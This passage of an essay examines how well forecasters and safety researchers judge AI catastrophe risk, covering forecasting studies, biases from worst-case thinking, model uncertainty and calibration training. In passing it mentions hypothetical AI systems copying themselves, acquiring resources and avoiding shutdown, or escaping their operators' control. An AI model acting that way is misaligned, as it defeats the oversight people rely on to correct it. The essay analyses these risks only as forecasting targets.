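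Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, using forecasts Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

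Experts on nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Over 10 and 25 years, the experts also beat a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change, a rate nobody could have known in advance.

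Experts on borders had no such advantage. Their average score was 0.097, slightly worse than the other forecasters' 0.092. Errors on border questions also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear proliferation as forecasts reached further ahead. This suggests that people who understand a subject well enough to forecast it over five years may keep some of their advantage over 25 years, but that studying a subject doesn't by itself give them an advantage.

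The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them classed as proliferation experts, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them classed as experts. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that change slowly, and they concede that they may have found skill by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Nuclear war was a harder test. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave the use of a nuclear weapon in combat an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. Their 25-year and 100-year forecasts were also more consistent with each other. If the yearly risk stays constant, an 11% risk in 25 years implies about 37% in a century, close to the experts' forecast of 40%. The others' 18% implies about 55%, but they forecast 42%.

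Anyone who wanted to defer to the better forecasters about the coming decades would therefore choose the experts. That choice would not help to narrow down the risk, though, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for the longer periods: 29% and 30% for 50 years, and 40% and 42% for a century.

The experts' better score also depended on a single outcome. If somebody had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the question would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the same forecasts would have made the experts look like the worse judges. Forecasters who give a disaster a lower probability than everyone else does will score best until it happens.

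### A collaboration between worried people and sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute next tried to find nearer events that would show which side was right about AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The Institute reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

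By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change came from the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups still disagreed.

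The organisers asked each side to look for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If nobody had found this by 2030, the worried group would be less worried, because AI would have improved for years without developing these abilities. If an evaluator did find it, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%.

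But the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. By Carlsmith's rule that today's estimate should equal the average of tomorrow's, they would go down to about 0.09% if it did not happen:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, although its answer could change their minds a great deal. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

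The sides also wanted different evidence. Most of the worried group's best questions were about whether researchers would make progress on alignment, though a long war between major powers would also change their estimates, perhaps because governments would spend heavily on AI. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or be caught seeking power in harmful ways. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but would respond to a real demonstration. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. Both would change their minds if people they respected did, which could spread mistakes as well as good evidence.

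The groups nearly agreed when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction. The worried group gave AI a 40% chance of causing such harm, and the sceptics gave it 30%. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is right.

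### What the 2030 questions could settle

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. The topics include AI research spending, employment, global temperature, deadly epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons. The Institute can then check whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 are still the most accurate after eight years. It plans to make the same comparison in 2050. Any result would be valuable because AI forecasters still lack enough resolved forecasts to judge their own calibration, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

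One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that was likely.

If the experts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on near-term questions, that would show they had a better idea of how fast AI was improving. It would not show that they are right about extinction, because the superforecasters gave extinction only a 1% chance even assuming that such AI would exist by 2070.

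To test whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to rare dangers, researchers would need rare events that people survive. They could ask many forecasters about several hundred of these, such as serious laboratory leaks, power-grid failures and AI systems escaping their operators' control, in places and years far enough apart to be mostly independent. If each event had a 1% chance of happening, about three in 300 would happen. A forecaster who gave each one 5% would expect 15, so an error of this size would show within a decade or so. The researchers could then check whether the best forecasters on ordinary questions also did best on the rare ones. If so, safety researchers would have some reason to defer to them about catastrophes that would begin with events of this kind. If not, safety researchers would do better to compare the two sides' arguments and watch for the evidence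 that each side has said would change its mind.

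## Does thinking about worst cases correct judgement or distort it?

Advocates of a security mindset and researchers who assume the worst both spend much of their time imagining disasters. Supporters of scored forecasting worry that this habit distorts people's estimates. Each side can cite psychological research. People tend to neglect disasters they have never seen, so picturing one might correct their judgement. But people who picture a disaster vividly also tend to stop weighing its probability, so doing so might make their judgement worse. Mary Phuong's distinction between expecting bad outcomes and choosing to work on them is useful only if someone who works on a disaster every day can still judge its probability.

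### Fear and probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that strong emotions make people attend to how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. His clearest evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Some participants imagined facing a possible $20 penalty and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, roughly in line with the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. Others imagined a painful but harmless electric shock. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

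Nobody in the shock experiment received a shock, and a related result from the same paper did not replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that people were more likely to prefer a kiss from a film star to cash when they had only a 1% chance of getting either. In 2018 a large replication project, Many Labs 2, repeated that experiment with more than 7,000 people and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The shock result may still be right, but the argument should not depend on it alone.

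In an experiment, Sunstein also asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students who read a plain description would pay $71 on average when the risk was one in a million and $194 when it was one in 100,000. Students who read a gruesome description would pay $133 and $241. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average by 173% in the plain version and 81% in the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. The firmer result is that students overall would pay only about twice as much to eliminate ten times the risk.

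People can ignore probability even when they aren't afraid. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these numbers, and most people have no sense of whether a risk of one in 100,000 is large.

In another study from Sunstein's review, closer to a safety researcher's situation, people named the highest price they would pay for various risky investments. The chance of a loss affected their prices but had little effect on how worried they said they were. A researcher could likewise write down a sensible estimate and feel just as alarmed as if it were ten times higher. Sunstein also reports that discussing an unlikely danger makes people more concerned, even when they mostly hear trustworthy reassurance. A team that talks about one failure for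 weeks may become more afraid of it without learning anything.

### How detail changes an estimate

Worst-case reasoning usually involves telling a detailed story, and details can change an estimate even when they are not frightening. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event, and that listing the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely. In one of their experiments, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the total was 73%.

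People may take a detailed question as a hint that the event is common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had each person take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. People knew the digit was arbitrary, so they had no reason to take it as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

A higher estimate can be more accurate. Disease kills roughly 16 times as many people as accidents, so the true share of natural deaths is around 90%, and the detailed question produced the better answer. Listing the routes to a disaster can similarly remind a researcher of ones they had forgotten. The size of the effect is also hard to predict. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities sometimes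 add up to more than 100% and sometimes less, so researchers cannot correct for the effect of detail by subtracting a fixed amount.

Whether someone overestimates or underestimates an event's probability depends on how they divide it up. Listing the stages it must pass through can make it seem too unlikely, as in Yudkowsky's multiple stage fallacy, while listing alternative routes to it can make it seem too likely. Two careful researchers with the same beliefs about AI could reach very different probabilities because one listed stages and the other listed routes.

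AI researchers also seem to judge a disaster more likely when a question names its cause. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so a disaster from loss of control cannot be more likely than a disaster from AI overall.

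People also change their estimates after hearing the case for concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it. The audience had chosen to attend, and they picked from broad ranges, so moving up one range looks like a big change. They may have been responding to good arguments or just to an evening spent picturing the disaster, and we can't tell which from the two medians alone.

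### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with the public. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger describes a survey that asked the public the same questions about extinction that experts and superforecasters had answered in the Institute's 2022 tournament. The median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

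The Institute then gave the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median probability of extinction was now one in 15 million, and of extinction caused by AI, one in 30 million. The first answers were 750,000 and 600,000 times higher.

The Institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show how much each mattered. When the Institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one remaining. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and used whatever number seemed to express that. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

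Knowing the odds of a comparable risk can also help people estimate better. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, and Karger said the actual figure was around one in 50,000. This is a single case, and there is no known rate for extinction as there is for deaths from stings.

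As of 2024, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller for them, because they are more used to probabilities and many had thought about these risks before. But a much smaller effect would still matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' 3% estimate of extinction from AI by a factor of ten, to 0.3%, their estimate would be below the 0.38% that superforecasters gave when they answered in percentages.

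On other questions, experts' answers do depend on how the question is asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI researchers gave different answers depending on whether they estimated the year by which an event would have a given probability of happening, or the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the difference appeared for every prediction in the survey.

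### Disasters nobody remembers

The case for picturing disasters starts from the fact that people prepare less for them when they have not recently experienced one. People who live on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. More people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the share falls as memories fade. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so we might expect people to prepare for it even less.

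Yudkowsky (2008) made this kind of argument in a survey of the biases that could affect judgements of global risks. In one study he discusses, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things cause death. The respondents thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than death from diabetes or stomach cancer. In general, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

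This counts against the claim that people neglect rare disasters, since they overestimated the rare causes. It fits better with the idea that people judge risks by how often they hear about them. An AI catastrophe has never happened, but many people have seen one in a film, so we cannot tell from the study whether they will overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Psychologists have since repeated many of the experiments in Yudkowsky's survey, mostly with success. Anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, is among the best replicated effects. The first Many Labs project repeated four anchoring experiments with 36 groups of participants and found large effects in all four. Researchers have also replicated hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along, and the conjunction fallacy, where people rate a detailed story as more probable than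 one part of it. The conjunction fallacy becomes less common when people count cases instead of giving probabilities.

Later studies have also reproduced the results on causes of death, though some of the pattern may be noise. Someone guessing about a cause that kills ten people a year can overestimate by thousands but underestimate by only ten. Yudkowsky's opening example of judging frequency by ease of recall has weaker support. People supposedly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words that begin with R are easier to recall. German researchers who tested a wider range of letters in 1998 found little sign of this bias. None of these replications involved extinction, so applying the results to it still means extrapolating.

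The same person can both neglect risks and overreact to them. In insurance experiments that Sunstein reviews, people paid little or nothing to insure against risks below a certain probability, and far more than the expected loss for risks above it. Peter Sandman's *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) describes a similar pattern, in which people exaggerate the risk of an unlikely disaster if it outrages them and dismiss it if it does not.

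Treating a small risk as zero can be sensible for one person on one occasion. In one study, 90% of people who learned that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip said they would not wear a seat belt. But over 40,000 trips, the chance is about 1%. An AI developer has a stronger reason than a driver to take tiny risks seriously, because a model that fails once in ten million requests and handles a billion requests a day will fail about 100 times a day.

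Picturing a disaster can make people take seriously a risk they had been treating as zero. Sunstein recommends it for this purpose in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, but warns that people can also overreact. The insurance experiments suggest that both will often happen, because people who start paying attention to a small risk tend to give it too much weight.

### Castle Bravo and the Space Shuttle

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout reached some of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the physics but left one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model of the reactions. The lithium-7 contributed most of the energy.

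A safety officer who prepared for the worst case in the designers' model would have planned for 8 megatons, a little over half the real yield. Asking which assumptions the prediction depended on would have been more useful, because somebody might then have checked whether the lithium-7 could react. But the officer still would not have known how often such predictions fail, or whether they tend to be too high or too low. The following month, another bomb in the same series produced only about a tenth of its expected yield.

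NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while its engineers thought it was nearer one in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. The physicist Richard Feynman reported this gap after helping to investigate the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th mission. The chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, if the engineers were right, and about 0.025% if the managers were. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' estimate by almost 900 to 1. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

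*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI researchers who warn of disaster with Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the Challenger launch. Like them, he had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to work with experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is only partly fair, because Boisjoly had examined seals that hot gas had damaged on an earlier flight, and nobody has comparable physical evidence about an AI takeover. People also remember Boisjoly because he was right, and engineers who warned of disasters that never happened are much harder to find.

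### When the calculation may be wrong

The managers' figure and the Castle Bravo prediction were both conditional on an argument that turned out to be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show how to allow for this possibility, which forecasters call model uncertainty. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A risk report provides only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability is:

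P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. A much lower calculated figure would hardly change this estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. A reader with the same doubts about the argument behind that figure should still put the risk at about one in a million.

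One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic guess about how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Doctors and nurses, who have strong reasons to get their sums right, make errors in about 1–2% of drug doses.

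A real argument of this kind contained a mistake. Before an earlier American collider began work, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a kind of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. It isn't, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and got an even lower bound of one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

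The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. In the example above, changing this term from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total from about one in a million to two in a billion. Someone who has been picturing the disaster may assume that a flawed argument means certain catastrophe, which would give a total of one in 1,000. Anyone using the formula still has to judge this risk, but stating it explicitly lets other people challenge it.

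Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not make it unsafe to drop a pencil, even though no argument that doing so is harmless is perfectly certain. When there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, they say, not doing it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

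Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most for claims that something is extremely safe. Suppose a developer calculates a one in 100,000 chance that a new model will cause a disaster. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. Carlsmith's original 5% estimate of existential catastrophe would change much less. With a 20% chance that his argument is flawed and a 1% risk if it is, the estimate would fall to 4.2%. People who are nearly certain of disaster should also lower their estimates. Someone who estimates a 99% risk, but sees a 10% chance that their argument is flawed and a 20% risk if it is, should lower their estimate to about 91%.

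A second, independent argument for safety is more useful than a more cautious version of the first. If two arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The case for the Large Hadron Collider's safety had three layers. Physicists argued first that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They then argued that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Finally, they argued that stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or else black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Adding arguments improves safety estimates only to the extent that the arguments do not share a mistake.

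### Schneier against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) argued against the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then treating it as certain. When a moderator at a security conference asked experts to describe their nightmare scenarios, Schneier answered that his was people continuing to talk about their nightmare scenarios.

He complained that people who think this way consider the risks of an action but not its benefits, and demand that its supporters prove that a disaster is impossible. They can also use worst cases to defend either side of a question. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without one the country might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy. He added that they pay more attention to what they can imagine than to what they know.

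Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, calls the "1% doctrine" attributed to Dick Cheney one of the clearest cases of worst-case thinking. Under this doctrine, the government should respond to a 1% chance of a grave threat as if it were a certainty. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $100 million, but a government that treats the attack as certain could justify spending 100 times as much to prevent it.

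Schneier had popularised the security mindset two years earlier, and his two positions are mostly compatible. When he realised that the ant farm company would post live ants to any address, he noticed a possible failure without predicting that anyone would receive unwanted ants or proposing that the company stop selling them. His later essay is about people who don't go on to ask how likely a failure is and what it would cost to prevent.

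Some tension remains between them, because someone looking for unknown flaws has to pay attention to what they can imagine. Schneier's main examples were terrorism and air travel, where governments have records of past attacks and accidents. Sunstein accepts that people who cannot assign any probabilities may do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Researchers disagree about whether probabilities can be assigned to AI catastrophe. Even if they can't, Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking can support either side still applies, because people who want to halt AI development and people who fear that a hostile government would then build it first can both point to a catastrophe.

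Christiano's method largely avoids these problems because he uses a failure story to reject a training method, not as evidence that disaster is likely.

Worst-case thinking therefore helps people find failures but misleads them when they estimate how often those failures happen. A team could write down its estimates before it imagines disasters, for example before a premortem, in which members suppose their plan has failed and explain why. They would then change an estimate only if somebody pointed out a route to failure they had missed, and would try to find out how often similar routes had led to failure before.

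A trial could test whether this division of labour works. The organisers would choose a few hundred planned AI deployments and randomly assign safety researchers to write detailed stories about how each might fail, either before or after estimating the chance of a serious incident. Half of the estimates would be given as percentages and half as odds. A year later, the organisers could count how many of the real failures each group had named and compare its estimates with the number of incidents. The result would show whether safety researchers make the same mistakes as the students and members of the public who took part in most existing experiments.

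## Can calibration and foresight be trained?

Supporters of scored forecasting believe that an hour of teaching can improve people's probability estimates. More experimentally minded researchers expect judgement to improve mainly through long practice at research. Coral, the security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogues, doubts that most people can learn a security mindset at all. Several teams have run good experiments on whether training makes people more accurate on questions they are given. There is much less evidence on whether it helps them notice problems without being prompted.

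### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for about three months on average.

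The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module that took about 45 minutes, or up to an hour in later versions. The module taught people to start from the record of similar cases, to average the estimates of different models, polls and experts, to extrapolate trends, and to watch for overconfidence and other common biases.

The table shows the average Brier scores of forecasters who worked alone. The project used the original version of the score, which is twice as large as the usual one, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

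| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Training improved these scores by 6–10%, and the project found gains of 6–12% in each of the tournament's four years. Trained forecasters were both better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. These are good gains for an hour of training, but forecasts improved more over the life of a question. In the first year, untrained forecasters' scores improved by 0.13 between a question's first and last weeks, about three times the improvement that training made to first-week forecasts. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe decades away can take the training, but can't wait for the news that makes forecasting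 easy in the last week.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts based on similar past cases were more accurate than the rest, while those based on the module's lessons in political science were not. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this doesn't prove that looking up past cases made their forecasts more accurate. If it did, the training may help less with AI, where forecasters disagree about which past cases are similar.

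*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, found no clear gain in accuracy from the training. It compared 214 trained and 199 untrained people who joined the project in its second, third or fourth year. The trained newcomers wrote longer explanations of their forecasts, with more facts and statistics, as the module recommended, but their forecasts were only 0.01 standard deviations more accurate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.2, while the project's four-year comparison implies gains of about 0.3 to 0.6. That comparison included many returning forecasters and left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so the training may mainly help people who keep forecasting. Since the newcomers' explanations changed without a clear improvement in their accuracy, the result is a reason not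 to judge a safety researcher's estimates by how well they explain them.

An experiment in another tournament supports the training. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people recruited online to take a 30-minute course or to read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. The questions covered subjects like elections, flu cases and oil prices. The trained group was 0.56 standard deviations more accurate, which would put the average trained forecaster ahead of about 71% of the untrained ones. Since both groups had something to read, the gain probably didn't come just from the extra attention.

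None of these scores measure foresight, because the organisers, not the forecasters, wrote the questions. In its first year, the Good Judgment Project tested something closer to foresight by training people to imagine more possible futures. This scenario training also improved scores, but Mellers and colleagues found that it helped less than the training in probability.

People may not be prepared for a danger even when a forecasting question names it. One question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained individuals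 (1.44 against 1.31, which correspond to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%). Anyone who uses base rates well will score badly when something rare happens, so this isn't evidence that training does harm, but it shows how little the training helps with the events that safety researchers most want to foresee.

### Learning to be less sure

People can become better calibrated without learning anything about the subject, because most start out overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 1,900 military and civilian security officials from over 40 countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

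Such a short lesson can work because most of the improvement comes from the simplest correction, which is to be less confident. On the usual scale, an official who says 90% about statements that are true 58% of the time will have an average Brier score of 0.35. Without learning anything more about the world, the official could improve that to 0.26 by saying 70% instead, which is close to the 0.24 from giving the correct figure of 58%.

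This correction backfires on people who are not overconfident. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course that took three to four hours. One exercise asks people to give a range for some quantity, then choose between winning a prize if the true number is in their range and winning it with a 90% chance on a wheel. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range. After the course, the analysts' ranges were better calibrated. But on true-or-false questions, they had started out underconfident and became more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general but no better at sensing when they were right. The study had no control group, though it is hard to see why the analysts would have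 changed in this way without the course.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a similar result among 300 novices, who judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time. Some saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Some saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, which were often close to 0% or 100%. Others saw only its yes-or-no answers. When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. They gave fewer extreme answers, but their ability to recognise cancer had not clearly improved more than the other groups'.

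Feedback doesn't reliably help either. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement even among people who saw a score after every answer and regularly learned whether they had been too confident.

If training only teaches safety researchers to be less extreme, one who estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe will raise that estimate, and one who estimates 99% will lower it. Both changes may be wise, given how often confident people are wrong, but they won't help anyone find out which researcher was closer to the truth.

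### Calibration games and prediction logs

In a calibration game, the player answers many factual questions, such as when Shakespeare was born, and the game compares the player's confidence with the results. *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018) announces one such game from Open Philanthropy. *Increasing the accuracy of our judgments* presents an app with thousands of questions, enough for many hours of practice.

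Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on clear thinking, became good at Open Philanthropy's game within a couple of hours. When he then began recording predictions about things he cared about, he found that the skill had not transferred very well. This is one person's experience, but it has plausible explanations. The game provides clear questions of much the same kind and gives the answers immediately. A researcher worried about a project has to work out what to predict before giving it a probability, and Arnold bets that most researchers never do this.

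A prediction log avoids part of the problem, because people practise on their own questions. On a site like Fatebook, a user might write "this experiment will replicate", give it 80%, and record the outcome later. *Sharpening Your Map* introduces a phone app that works the same way and graphs how often predictions at each level of confidence came true.

However, these logs fill up slowly. Suppose a researcher's 80% predictions come true 70% of the time. After 64 of them, the researcher should expect about 45 successes instead of 51, a gap just about large enough to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. At one such prediction a week, that takes more than a year. Within a fellowship or a doctorate, a researcher could therefore learn something from a log of predictions about weekly experiments, but not from one about which research agendas will succeed.

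### Planning a puzzle before making a move

Arnold wanted an exercise that was more like planning research. He chose "Baba Is You", a video game in which players push words around to change the rules of each level. People normally solve levels by trying things out, but Arnold asked players to study a level, write a complete plan for solving it and give each step a probability before making any moves. If they didn't know how some part of the level worked, they had to guess.

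*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024) describes what happened when three junior alignment researchers tried the exercise, each alone with Arnold. Each looked at the level for a while, decided that it was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another assumption that they would not normally have believed, and gave it 70% too. Each researcher failed three times. Eight of the nine predictions were at about 70%, and the other was at 60% because one researcher lowered an estimate after being wrong.

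If each probability had been right, given what the player knew by then, and the three players' results were independent, the chance of nine failures would have been:

0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026

This is about one in 38,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The failure to learn between attempts is at least as striking. A player might start out thinking it equally likely that their plans work 70% of the time or 10% of the time. After two failures, the player should be 90% sure of the lower figure and give the third plan only a 16% chance of working.

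The players assumed whatever they needed in order to win, as Amber proposes to do in Yudkowsky's second dialogue. They had a better excuse than she did, because a puzzle's designer guarantees that it has a solution. So if only one assumption seems to make a level solvable, that is some evidence for the assumption. But the players underestimated the chance that they had overlooked another solution. An alignment researcher who reasons this way also has to allow for the possibility that no solution exists.

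A later group of younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of them rather pessimistic, did better. One made a correct plan at the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and failed every time. Bob had expected surprises but made kinds of mistakes Bob had not considered, and left unsure whether long-term planning was possible. A calibrated person would fail three such attempts one time in eight, so Bob's probabilities may have been fine even though Bob did not foresee how the plans would fail.

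This was a handful of people with no control group, so the second group may have done better because of experience, pessimism or easier levels. One of the first three players started near the level where they had previously stopped, and people often stop at a level that is unusually hard for them. Arnold points out that puzzle designers also set out to mislead, although he thinks real research problems are mostly harder and less clear. Some people who later tried the exercise at a meetup complained that nobody would tackle a research question without experimenting first. That is true of most research, but the exercise is meant for cases in which a first attempt would be too expensive or dangerous.

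### Arnold's training programme

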